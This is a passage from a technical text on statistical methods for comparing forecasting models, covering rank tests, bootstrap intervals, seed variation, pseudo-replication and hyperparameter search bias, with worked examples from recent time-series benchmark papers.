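The ensemble is significantly better than all three rivals with Holm's correction, but with Bonferroni's it is significantly better than only the naive forecast. The researcher has to choose the ensemble as the method of interest before seeing the results, because choosing it for coming out best would make the smaller number of comparisons misleading.

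Demšar gives a real example of such disagreements. He compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets: one with two settings fixed in advance, two with one of these settings tuned, and one with both tuned. The Friedman test with the Iman–Davenport correction was significant (3.69 against a critical value of 2.85). But the largest gap in average rank was 1.18, less than the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.25, so the follow-up test did not identify any pair that differed. When Demšar compared the tuned versions only with the untuned one, one was significantly better under the Bonferroni–Dunn test and two were under Holm's correction.

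### Objections to average ranks

A method's average rank depends on the other methods in the table, so the Nemenyi test's result for any pair does too. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example in which methods A and B each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin. A test of A and B alone gives a p-value of 1. Adding three more methods moved their average ranks 1.5 apart, above the Nemenyi test's critical difference of 1.4. Two of the added methods always beat A but lost to B wherever B did well, which widened the gap in rank between A and B on those data sets.

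Papers on ensembles can easily create this problem, because they often include several versions of the proposed method. Suppose we replace the tree model and the naive forecast in the table with two weaker versions of the ensemble, whose errors are always slightly larger than the ensemble's. The single model drops from second to fourth place on the seven data sets where the ensemble wins, and stays first on data set 4. The gap between the average ranks of the ensemble and the single model is now 2.5, above the critical difference of 1.66, although neither method's errors have changed.

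The other methods in a comparison can also make the average-rank test miss a real difference between two methods. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with 20 data sets, the sign test detected the difference between two methods 94% of the time. After they added three much better methods, the average-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. The added methods did not change the gap between the two, but in the formula for $CD$ the variance of a gap grows with the number of methods. This follows from treating every ordering of the methods as equally likely, which is the hypothesis that the Friedman test has just rejected.

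The effect also occurs with real results. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 54 data sets, including naive Bayes and a more elaborate version of it. Adding two of the other five classifiers to this pair gives ten possible tables of four. The pair differed significantly in seven of these tables and not in the other three. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in every case, because it uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared.

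They therefore recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with Wilcoxon or sign tests and a correction for multiple comparisons. This seems right, although the result still depends partly on the pool. In the example above, a slightly better tree model could have had a p-value of 0.039. Holm's correction would have stopped at that comparison, and the ensemble's lead over the single model would no longer have been significant. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. With few data sets, the correction can make it impossible to reject any hypothesis. For example, with eight data sets and no tied errors, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/256=0.0078$, but five methods have ten pairs, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.005.

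Some critics go further and reject the Friedman test itself, along with other omnibus tests, which test whether any of the methods differ. Researchers usually care about particular pairs, and they can test those directly because Holm's correction controls false positives without a preliminary test. In the example, the Friedman test rejects the null hypothesis partly because the naive forecast is poor, which was already clear. These critics also argue that a p-value has no clear meaning when the data sets are a diverse collection instead of a random sample, and they prefer to estimate the size of the difference.

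The first argument is convincing if the researcher chose the comparisons in advance, but the Friedman test is still a reasonable start for an open-ended search through many methods. The second argument applies to every method of inference from a benchmark, including the confidence intervals that the critics prefer. Demšar accepts that researchers often misuse significance tests, but thinks that tests done correctly give some reassurance that a result is not due to chance. He adds that a test should not decide whether a paper deserves publication.

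Ranks also discard the size of the differences in accuracy. A method that wins narrowly on most data sets but fails badly on a few can have a better average rank than a method that is never far behind. Someone who needs to avoid bad failures may prefer the second method.

### Win rates, skill scores and the bootstrap

For their benchmark, *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues chose confidence intervals over the Nemenyi test, which they consider too conservative and uninformative about the size of differences. They report two measures for each pair of methods. Let $E_{rj}$ be the error of method $j$ on task $r$, averaged over forecast origins, and let $R$ be the number of tasks. The pairwise win rate is the share of tasks on which $j$ beats $k$, with ties as half-wins:

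$$W_{jk}=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\mathbf 1[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right).$$

The pairwise skill score is the average proportional reduction in error, calculated with a geometric mean:

$$S_{jk}=1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{rk}}\right).$$

Each ratio is limited to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task cannot dominate. In the invented example, the ensemble beats the single model often but not by much, with a win rate of $7/8=87.5\%$ and a skill score of 2.5%.

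For an overall ranking, they average each method's win rate over all its $M-1$ opponents. This gives the same order as the average rank $\bar R_j$, because the average win rate is $1-(\bar R_j-1)/(M-1)$. The ranking therefore also depends on which methods are in the benchmark, unlike the pairwise measures.

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
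2. Keep every method's error on each drawn task, and recompute the win rates and skill scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The 95% interval for each measure runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its values.

A difference is significant at about the 5% level if the interval for the win rate excludes 50% or the interval for the skill score excludes zero. With 100 tasks, the interval for a win rate of 60% extends about ten points either way, so a method must win about 60 tasks to be significantly ahead.

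This way of building intervals works less well with few tasks. For the eight invented data sets, the interval for the win rate is 62.5% to 100%, which excludes 50% even though the sign test's p-value is 0.070. The interval for the skill score is roughly 0.8% to 4.1%, narrower than the 0.3% to 4.6% given by a $t$-interval on the logarithms of the same ratios.

On *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues found that Chronos-2, a model pretrained on large collections of series, was significantly better than every other model they tested. Two other pretrained models, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, had skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2% relative to a seasonal naive forecast. A leaderboard without intervals would have placed TiRex second, but the pairwise intervals did not show which of the two was better, and a different choice of tasks could have reversed their order.

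The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. The benchmark's 21 models form 210 pairs, so anyone who searches all of them for significant differences should expect some false positives. A claim that one model, chosen in advance, beats every other needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the model must be significantly better in all 20 comparisons.

Resampling tasks also does not directly measure how the results would change in another period or after retraining, because the bootstrap treats every entry in the table of errors as fixed. On eight of the 100 tasks, the error comes from a single forecast origin. The bootstrap includes luck that is independent across tasks, since it adds to the variation between them, but misses luck that tasks share, such as a pandemic that affects many of them or an unusually good training run for a pretrained model that then forecasts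 all 100.

### What counts as one observation

The bootstrap also assumes that the tasks are independent, but many of those in *fev-bench* are related. Shchur and colleagues count 96 data sets, but they treat the same measurements at different frequencies as separate data sets. The benchmark contains the ETT data on electricity transformers and the ERCOT energy data at four frequencies each. Another 15 tasks come from one collection of cloud-computing metrics, and six come from UK COVID-19 data. Grouping the tasks by source leaves about 40 groups.

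If $n$ tasks come in groups of $m$, and the differences between two methods have correlation $r$ within a group, the tasks are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+r(m-1)}$$

independent ones. When groups differ in size, the right value of $m$ is the average group size from the point of view of a random task, which is 4.6 here. With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks would be worth about 48, and the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. The real correlation is unknown and probably differs between pairs of methods. A simple remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single tasks.

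Forecasts of the same data at several horizons cause the same problem. A paper that tests eight data sets at four horizons has 32 columns of results, but the errors at 96 and 192 steps come from the same series and overlapping periods. A Friedman test on all 32 columns would have a critical difference half as large as a test on eight, but most of the apparent gain in precision would be false. Scaling the errors and averaging them over the horizons before the test keeps the number of observations at eight.

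Other studies count each series separately. Godahewa, Webb and colleagues (2022), who introduced a tree-based forecasting model and an ensemble of ten such trees in *SETAR-Tree*, ran a Friedman test on the ranks from each of the 5,598 series in eight data sets. They reasoned that the trained methods forecast each series separately and that averaging over data sets first would discard much of the information. They also considered the data sets similar enough in size that none would dominate.

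The data sets actually range from 100 to 1,490 series, and four collections of daily sales and web traffic supply 82% of the total. A larger problem is that the series within a data set are not independent. One trained model forecasts them all, often over the same dates, so a lucky training run or an unusual holiday season can affect hundreds of series at once. By the formula above, 1,000 series whose differences have a correlation of only 0.05 provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Treating each series as an observation can support a claim about other series from the same eight sources, but there are still only eight observations for a claim about new data sets.

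With enough observations, practically any difference becomes significant. In *QUITOBENCH*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on 1,290 series of application traffic from the payment platform Alipay. They tested each model on each series in 18 configurations (three lengths of input history, three horizons and two ways of handling related series), which produced 232,200 results. They used Wilcoxon tests to compare CrossFormer, a neural network that had the best average rank, with each of the other nine models. All nine differences were significant, and the largest p-value was about $10^{-66}$.

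The number 232,200 exaggerates the evidence, because it counts the ten models' results separately and treats the 18 configurations as independent. The tests appear to have used 1,290 pairs, one for each series, because the smallest p-value was $3\times10^{-212}$, close to the minimum that a Wilcoxon test can give with that many pairs. Even 1,290 overstates the number of independent observations, because all the series come from one company and share the same test period of about three weeks in the summer of 2023.

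Xue and colleagues recognise that statistical significance means little at this scale, so they also report Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. For CrossFormer against the runner-up, Chronos-2, $d$ was only −0.067, and they conclude that the best models are practically equivalent. But CrossFormer's mean absolute error was 0.279, 11% lower than Chronos-2's 0.314, and that reduction could be valuable to someone planning server capacity. Dividing the difference of 0.035 by 0.067 gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is larger than either model's mean error. Series in this benchmark vary so much in difficulty that even a useful improvement has a small $d$. A skill score with an interval would be easier to interpret.

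They also tested whether pretrained models as a group differ from neural networks trained on the benchmark's own data. The test compared 69,660 results from three pretrained models with 116,100 results from five of the other networks, and gave a p-value of 0.11. But a claim about the two kinds of model has only eight observations behind it, one per model.

Very small p-values also did not guarantee that the same model would win on other data. Xue and colleagues compared their ranking with one from Timer, a collection of widely used public data sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, but CrossFormer fell from first to fourth and TiRex rose from fifth to first. Some of this may be because the models were not trained on the Timer data.

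A benchmark can have thousands of series but very few data sets. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) used one data set with 5,561 London households and another with 73 households in the United States. Transformers, a type of neural network, seemed to do better on the least represented groups of households, but this advantage was not statistically robust and did not hold consistently across the two data sets. Testing on the London households alone could not have revealed that inconsistency.

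### Which data sets the results apply to

Even if the data sets are independent, they are not a random sample, and researchers may choose ones that suit the methods they study. Godahewa and colleagues mostly chose data sets on which tree-based models were already known to forecast well, and added two tourism data sets for diversity. This is sensible for developing a tree-based model, but it means that a significant result applies, at best, to data sets that suit such models.

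No test can detect this kind of selection from the results. In Demšar's experiments, biasing the choice of data sets changed the measured difference between the same two classifiers. A researcher whose choice of data sets favours ensembles, even unintentionally, would get a small p-value for the same reason.

Researchers can check how much the results depend on the mix of tasks. Shchur and colleagues recalculated their ranking with equal weight for each of seven domains, and then for each of six groups of frequencies. The ranking stayed nearly the same, with Chronos-2 first each time. One change was that an ensemble of statistical models overtook TFT, a neural network, in average win rate when frequencies were weighted equally. The ensemble had 46% against TFT's 51% with all tasks weighted equally, and 53% against 46% with frequencies weighted equally. The second weighting gives more influence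 to monthly, quarterly and yearly series, which are scarce in the benchmark. TFT still had the higher skill score under that weighting, by 27% to 23%, so the choice between the two depends on whether the user cares more about how often a method wins or by how much.

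## Experiments that retrain the same model from different random starts

A bootstrap over tasks leaves out the variation between training runs. To measure it, researchers repeat the training and change only the seed.

### How much the error varies

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, trained EntroPE with five seeds and kept the other settings the same. EntroPE is a transformer that divides a series at points where the next value is hard to predict. The table gives the standard deviation of EntroPE's mean squared error across seeds, as a percentage of the mean (calculated from rounded figures).

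| Data set | 96 steps ahead | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| ETTh2 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| ETTm1 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| ETTm2 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Weather | 0.6% | below 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Claimed gains are often only slightly larger than this. EntroPE's average error over eight data sets was 3.2% below that of PatchTST, an older transformer, and Lu and colleagues reported leads of about 2–5% for ReNF using one seed. On Weather, a 3% lead is several times the seed noise. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, if both methods' errors had a standard deviation of 2.8% across seeds, a method that was truly 3% better would still have the higher error in about 22% of single-run comparisons.

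Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 2.8% on ETTh1 corresponds to 0.013 in mean squared error. If the errors are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.008 to 0.037.

Some models vary far more from seed to seed than others on the same data. Yang, Tang and Li (2025), in *DMSC*, trained several networks with five seeds each. On electricity consumption 720 steps ahead, iTransformer had a mean squared error of 0.244 with a standard deviation of 0.022, or 9% of the mean. PatchTST's standard deviation was 0.001, or 0.4% of its mean. Researchers therefore can't use one model's seed variation as an estimate for another's.

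Some claimed gains are much larger than seed noise. Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng (2026), in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting*, introduced CoRE, which corrects the forecasts of an already trained network as new observations arrive. They ran it with ten seeds on each of the 168 combinations of seven networks, six data sets and four horizons. The standard deviation across seeds was never above 0.0130. On average, CoRE reduced the error by 26% relative to the uncorrected networks and by 11% relative to COSA, an earlier correction method.

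However, each run retrained only the corrector and kept the underlying networks fixed, so these standard deviations leave out the noise from training those networks. The largest standard deviation also occurred in a setting where CoRE lost to another earlier method, TAFAS, by 0.4235 to 0.4148.

The smallest variation between runs is in *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026), which describes a pretrained model with only 146,505 parameters. Three training runs scored within 0.0009 of each other, around a mean of 0.774, where the score is a geometric mean of relative errors over 97 benchmark configurations. One reason is that Steinhauser averages the weights from eight late stages of each run, which removes most of the variation between runs. The score also averages over many data sets, so chance gains on one can cancel chance losses on another.

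Even fixing the seed does not make a run exactly repeatable. Steinhauser notes that the order in which several processors add numbers can change the last digits of the result. Steinhauser also reports that switching to higher-precision arithmetic changed the error by about 0.001 on two configurations.

### Lucky seeds

The effect of weight initialisation on benchmark results was well known before these studies, and Bouthillier and colleagues had measured it alongside other sources of variance. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 seeds. He found that the overall variance was not very large, but that it was easy to find a seed that did much better or worse than average.

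This is what we should expect from searching. If errors are normally distributed across seeds, the best of $n$ runs is on average this far below the mean:

| Runs searched | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations below the mean | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 |

An earlier comparison of EntroPE with 15 other models used the result from EntroPE's best seed and took many of the other models' results from another paper. Abeywickrama and colleagues now label that comparison clearly and use the mean of three seeds for most of their main results. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, picking the best of five seeds would lower the error from 0.468 to about 0.453. This 3% reduction, with no change to the model, is about as large as EntroPE's improvement over PatchTST.

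### What a t-test over seeds answers

Suppose two methods each have $S$ training runs on one data set, with mean errors $\bar L_A$ and $\bar L_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$. Since the seeds of different networks do not pair up, the natural test is Welch's $t$-test, which treats the runs as two separate samples:

$$\text{statistic}=\frac{\bar L_A-\bar L_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/S}}.$$

A significant result means the difference is unlikely to come from luck in training. If someone retrained both methods on the same data and scored them on the same test period, the better method would probably have the better average score again.

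Here is the test for three of EntroPE's leads over its closest rival. Errors are averaged over the four horizons, with three seeds per method.

| Data set | EntroPE | Closest rival | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.427 ± 0.004 | TimeMosaic, 0.437 ± 0.004 | −3.1 | 0.04 |
| ETTh2 | 0.369 ± 0.005 | TimeMosaic, 0.375 ± 0.002 | −1.9 | 0.16 |
| Solar | 0.239 ± 0.003 | CALF, 0.242 ± 0.001 | −1.6 | 0.22 |

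Random variation between seeds could easily explain the leads on ETTh2 and Solar. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each method needs roughly $16\,s^2/\delta^2$ seeds, where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $\delta$ is the true difference. Detecting a 2% lead takes about 31 seeds per method when the standard deviation is 2.8%. When it is 0.3%, as on Weather, three seeds per method are plenty.

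The test cannot show whether the lead would hold in another set-up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreqLens*, trained iTransformer on road traffic data with five seeds. For forecasts of 96 steps from a history of 96, its mean squared error was 0.442, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Abeywickrama and colleagues report 0.407 for the same model, data set, history and horizon. The gap is nearly 40 times that standard deviation, so something other than the seed must differ between the two studies, such as the settings or the data processing.

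The test also doesn't support a claim about other data. Yang and colleagues compared their model, DMSC, with four other models on four data sets and four horizons, and ran a paired $t$-test over five seeds in each case. More than two-thirds of the p-values were below 0.05, which they consider solid evidence that the gains are robust. This is good evidence that training luck did not produce most of the gains, but a claim about new data sets would rest on only four observations, one per data set, however many tests the researchers ran.

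Their table also marks DMSC as significantly better than TimeMixer on electricity consumption 192 steps ahead, although DMSC's mean absolute error was higher (0.258 against 0.254). A two-sided test can give a small p-value for a difference in either direction, so which model had the lower error has to be checked separately.

### Tiny p-values in FreqLens

FreqLens is a network that learns which cycles, such as daily or weekly ones, matter for a forecast. Chen and colleagues compared it with two other methods on the Weather and Traffic data sets, using paired $t$-tests over five seeds. For squared error, every p-value was below 0.001. The standardised effects (the mean difference divided by a standard deviation) ranged from 71 to 250, while in most fields an effect of 0.8 counts as large.

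These figures do not match the paper's own table of results, where the means and standard deviations imply effects of about 18 to 44. On Traffic, the differences used in the tests are also larger than the differences between the published means. The test table lists a significant advantage in absolute error for FreqLens over iTransformer on Traffic, although FreqLens had the higher error (0.362 against 0.302).

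Effects of 18 to 44 are still enormous. The reason is that the denominator contains only the variation between training runs, which is small. It contains none of the variation between data sets, which the paper's main table shows to be huge:

| Mean squared error, 96 steps | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Weather | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqLens | 0.272 | 0.295 | 0.076 | 0.221 | 0.081 | 0.268 | 0.761 |
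| iTransformer | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.344 | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.442 | 0.163 |
| Change | −30% | −2% | −78% | +20% | −54% | −39% | +367% |

Welch's test, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, gives a statistic of −34 on Weather, where FreqLens was better, and +37 on Electricity, where it was worse. Both p-values are far below 0.001. Someone who had tested only one of these datasets would have been almost certain which method was better, but their answer would have depended on the dataset they chose.

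We can estimate how the two methods would compare on new data sets by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their errors on each data set and running a $t$-test on the seven values. FreqLens's error is 18% lower by geometric mean, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% lower to 95% higher, and the p-value is 0.59. The standardised effect is now about 0.2. The evidence may be even weaker than this, because four of the seven data sets come from the same source.

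On ETTm1, FreqLens had less than a quarter of iTransformer's error, and no other method in the table had an error below 0.34. Chen and colleagues say that they checked for leakage of test data and that all five runs had similarly low errors. The gap could still come from a difference in how the errors were calculated. Running more seeds would not reveal this, because every run would share the same mistake.

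### More seeds or more data sets

A simple model shows how the two kinds of variation combine. Let $x_{ds}$ be the difference in error between two methods on data set $d$ in repetition $s$, where each repetition retrains both methods:

$$x_{ds}=\mu+a_d+e_{ds}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean difference over all data sets of interest. The term $a_d$ is how far the true difference on data set $d$ departs from $\mu$, with standard deviation $t$ (not to be confused with the $t$-statistic). The term $e_{ds}$ is training noise, with standard deviation $s$. With $D$ data sets and $S$ repetitions on each, the average of all $x_{ds}$ contains the average of $D$ independent values of $a_d$ and of $DS$ independent values of $e_{ds}$. Its variance is therefore

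$$\frac{t^2}{D}+\frac{s^2}{DS}.$$

Adding seeds reduces only the second term. The table gives the standard error of the mean difference for $t=5$ and $s=2$, both in percentage points of error.

| Data sets | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | Unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

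With ten data sets, even unlimited seeds reduce the standard error by only 7%. Adding two data sets with one seed each would reduce it slightly more. With 50 training runs per method, the standard error is 0.76 for 50 data sets with one seed each and 1.61 for ten data sets with five seeds each.

A researcher who treats the 50 results from ten data sets as independent, a mistake called pseudo-replication, will calculate a standard error of about 0.73 instead of 1.61. If the methods were equally good on average, a nominal 5% test would then find a significant difference more than a third of the time. The remedy is to average each data set's results over seeds, then test the ten averages.

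The best number of seeds depends on costs. If adding a data set costs $c_D$, apart from training, and each repetition costs $c_R$, the smallest variance for a given budget comes from

$$S=\frac st\sqrt{\frac{c_D}{c_R}}.$$

With $t=5$ and $s=2$, two seeds per data set are best if preparing another data set takes as much work as 25 repetitions. If preparation takes little work, one seed is enough. Extra seeds help more when training is erratic (large $s$) and the difference between the methods is similar across data sets (small $t$). With $t=1$, $s=5$ and ten data sets, going from one seed to five would reduce the standard error from 1.61 to 0.77. Running a few seeds on each data set also makes it possible to estimate $s$, since variation between seeds can't be separated from variation between data sets with only one run on each.

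The second term of the formula also explains why one seed can be enough for an average over many settings. Deng and colleagues used one seed to compare COSA with CoRE and with a version of COSA that had as many parameters as CoRE, averaging over 24 combinations of data set and horizon. CoRE's standard deviations imply that training noise gives such an average a standard error of only about 0.0009. If both versions of COSA are as noisy as CoRE, CoRE's lead of 0.031 over COSA is about 25 standard errors. The larger COSA's lead of 0.003 is only about 2.3 standard errors, so it is much less secure. Both calculations cover only the variation from retraining on the same six data sets.

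Steinhauser measured variation across both seeds and data sets for one component of TinyCast, a detector that finds the main cycles in a series. Removing the detector raised the score (lower is better) by 0.0071, about eight times the spread across three seeds. But when Steinhauser resampled the 28 data sets, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0013 to 0.0177, which includes zero. The detector very probably helps on this benchmark, but it might not help on other data sets.

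Resampling the 97 configurations instead gave a slightly narrower interval. The detector's advantage over the seed 42 run was then just significant, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.0157, but its advantage over the seed 43 and 44 runs was not. A paper with only the seed 42 run could have reported a significant improvement.

### Pretrained models with one checkpoint

The formula assumes that researchers train a new network for each data set, so that a lucky run affects only one result. A pretrained model is different because one training run produces the forecasts for the whole benchmark. If a run can be better or worse everywhere by an amount with standard deviation $u$, the variance becomes

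$$\frac{t^2}{D}+\frac{u^2}{S}+\frac{s^2}{DS}.$$

Adding data sets does not reduce the middle term. With 100 data sets, $t=5$, $s=2$ and $u=1$, the standard error is 1.14 with one training run and 0.68 with five. Ignoring $u$ would understate the standard error for one run as 0.54. Large benchmarks therefore make repeated training more important for pretrained models, unless $u$ is negligible.

Users usually cannot find out whether it is, because developers tend to release only one checkpoint (one set of trained weights), and $u$ can't be estimated from a single run. Users can repeat any fine-tuning with new seeds, but every repetition starts from the same pretrained weights. TinyCast is an exception because Steinhauser released the training code and the model is so small that one training run took less than eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards. Its small spread across seeds is encouraging,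 but models thousands of times larger may vary more.

This limitation matters less to someone who will use the released checkpoint, because they, like Dietterich's blood-cell firm, need to know only how those particular weights perform. It matters more when a paper credits a pretrained model's lead to its architecture or training data, because another training run with the same architecture and data might have done worse.

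### What seed ensembles gain

The gain from an ensemble of networks trained from different seeds depends on how much their forecasts differ. Networks with equal errors can still make very different forecasts, so small differences in error between seeds do not rule out a large gain.

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles for Time Series Classification*, found this pattern on a large scale. They classified whole series, for example as normal or abnormal heartbeats, rather than forecasting. On each of 85 data sets, they trained ResNet, a convolutional network, from ten random starts, then averaged the ten networks' class probabilities. They compared all eleven classifiers using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

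The ten single networks did not differ significantly from each other, but the ensemble had a significantly better average rank. The same happened with five other kinds of network. This result is more informative than a similar one for squared error, because accuracy is not a convex measure and averaging could have lowered it.

Each data set had only one ensemble, made up of the same ten networks it was tested against. One ensemble per data set can still support a claim about new data sets, because the networks were trained separately on each of the 85 data sets, so random variation from training was largely independent across them and mostly averaged out. Testing the ensemble against its own members does not bias the expected difference, because each member is a typical single run. But the ten comparisons all involve the same ensemble, so they are not ten independent confirmations.

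Combining different kinds of network helped further only when the weaker kinds were left out. An ensemble of all 60 networks was not significantly better than an ensemble of ten ResNets. An ensemble of only the three strongest kinds beat the ResNet ensemble on 45 data sets, tied on 18 and lost on 22. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose those three kinds after seeing results on the same 85 data sets, so the advantage on new ones may be smaller.

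They also give an example of an error that extra seeds would probably not fix. On one small data set, ResNet and another network were right only 30% of the time, while a third kind of network was right 92% of the time. If ResNets trained from different seeds all fail in the same way, averaging them does not correct the error.

How the runs' forecasts are combined can also affect accuracy. Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone, in *Neural Network Ensemble Operators for Time Series Forecasting* (2014), compared the mean, median and mode of networks' forecasts. They estimated the mode by smoothing the forecasts into a density curve and taking its peak. The mode was the most accurate, followed by the median, and the mean did relatively poorly.

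A failed training run can distort the mean of an ensemble's forecasts much more than the median or mode. Suppose five networks forecast 98, 100, 101, 103 and 160. The mean is 112.4, the median is 101, and with moderate smoothing the mode is 100.5. If the outcome is near 100, only the mean is far off. The median and mode don't have this advantage when all the runs are sound.

With a single series, even a very large seed ensemble can't show how a method would perform on new data. Paranhos (2020), in *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks*, forecast US inflation and found that a recurrent network, which processes the months in sequence, beat an ordinary neural network at horizons of one and two years. Averaging the forecasts from 1,400 random starts of such a network would divide the standard deviation of their seed-specific part by about 37. But there would still be only one history of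 US inflation, so evidence that one network beats the other would have to come from a test over forecast origins.

### Repeating an ensemble fairly

Measuring a ten-member ensemble's training noise with five repetitions takes 50 training runs, split into five groups that share no members. If the ensemble also learns weights or selects members, each repetition must redo that step.

Drawing many overlapping ensembles from one pool saves computation but understates how much ensembles vary. Twenty networks can form 184,756 different ensembles of ten, but these still come from only 20 independent training runs, and any two share five members on average. The variance among them is therefore only about half the variance among ensembles trained separately.

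The single model needs the same treatment. Across seeds, EntroPE's error on ETTh1 at 720 steps had a mean of 0.468 and a standard deviation of 0.013. Suppose an ensemble of ten has an error of 0.455, which is 3% better than a typical single run. The best of ten single runs would have an error of about 0.448 and the worst about 0.488, so the ensemble would be 2% worse than the best and 7% better than the worst. Neither of those comparisons is fair, but a researcher can fairly compare the ensemble with a run chosen by its validation error, if they repeat that choice with new sets of runs.

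Ensembles need fewer repetitions than single models because averaging also removes much of the noise in their error. With $K$ members, the standard deviation across repetitions falls to roughly $1/\sqrt K$ of a single run's, which would be about 0.004 in this example. But each repetition requires training $K$ models. For a fixed amount of computation, the comparison is then most precise when each method gets half, which means training $K$ single models for every ensemble. A researcher with enough computation for 60 runs could train three ensembles of ten and 30 single models.

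## Re-runs of published comparisons with tuned single models

Running a method with more random seeds does not make up for poor settings, because every run uses the same settings. Before training a network, a researcher chooses its learning rate, number of layers and input length (the number of past values it receives for each forecast). The developers of a new method usually search for good values, but they often run older methods with default settings or copy those methods' reported forecast errors from another paper. Several teams have repeated published comparisons with a similar search for every model, and the new methods' leads mostly shrank or disappeared.

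### How a search creates a winner

Searching over settings produces lucky results just as searching over seeds does. With normally distributed noise, the best of 40 equally good settings looks on average 2.16 standard deviations better than it is, while a baseline run only once has no such advantage.

In practice some settings are better than others, so a search finds real improvements as well as lucky results. Let the settings' true errors have standard deviation $v$, let the noise have standard deviation $e$, and let $m_n$ be the expected distance of the best of $n$ draws from the mean, in standard deviations. For the setting with the lowest measured error,

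$$\text{real gain over an average setting}=\frac{m_n v^2}{\sqrt{v^2+e^2}},\qquad \text{luck}=\frac{m_n e^2}{\sqrt{v^2+e^2}}.$$

The luck is the amount by which the measured error is too low. Here are both for $v=3$ and $e=2$, in percent of the model's error:

| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Luck | 0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

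The table helps separate three faults that often occur together. One is an untuned baseline. If a researcher tries 40 settings of a new method, picks one on validation data and then measures its test error, any luck in the validation score does not carry over, because the test data have their own noise. The new method will still beat an equally good baseline with an average setting by 5.4%. This lead is real, but the same search would have improved the baseline just as much.

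Another fault is tuning on the test data, which adds luck to the reported result and raises the apparent lead to 7.8%. Giving both methods the same number of tries on the test data doesn't fully solve this, because picking the best result favors the method with noisier results.

The third fault is unequal compute. If a researcher tries 100 settings for the new method and ten for the baseline, the new method's expected lead is 2.4%, even if the researcher uses validation data correctly for both. A default setting is often better than an average one from the search range, so tuning may help less than the table suggests.

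An ensemble of ten networks also uses ten training runs, which could instead test ten settings of a single model. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts reduces squared error by 9%, compared with 3.8% from the search in this example. But if the settings differed more, with $v=8$, the search would reduce it by about 12%, and the tuned single model would beat the ensemble. Which method is better in practice depends on how much the settings affect error on real data.

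### Five published winners in one re-run

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, re-ran the five leading models of TSLib, a popular benchmark for long-horizon forecasting. For each model, they searched over input length, learning rate, number of layers and model size in up to 40 trials. They chose the settings with the lowest validation loss and trained the final model with three seeds. They repeated this on 14 data sets with four horizons each, training more than 3,500 networks in total.

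For each model, the table shows how often it had the lowest squared error in the paper that introduced it, and its average rank in the re-run. Five equally good models would each have an average rank near 3.

| Model | Wins in its own paper | Average rank in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 88% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 81% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33% | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 86% | 2.93 |

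How the original papers counted wins also affected these percentages. The iTransformer paper averaged the four ETT data sets into one, which raised the model's share of wins from 33% to 71%. TimeMixer won 94% of comparisons when all models had the same settings, and 81% after a hyperparameter search.

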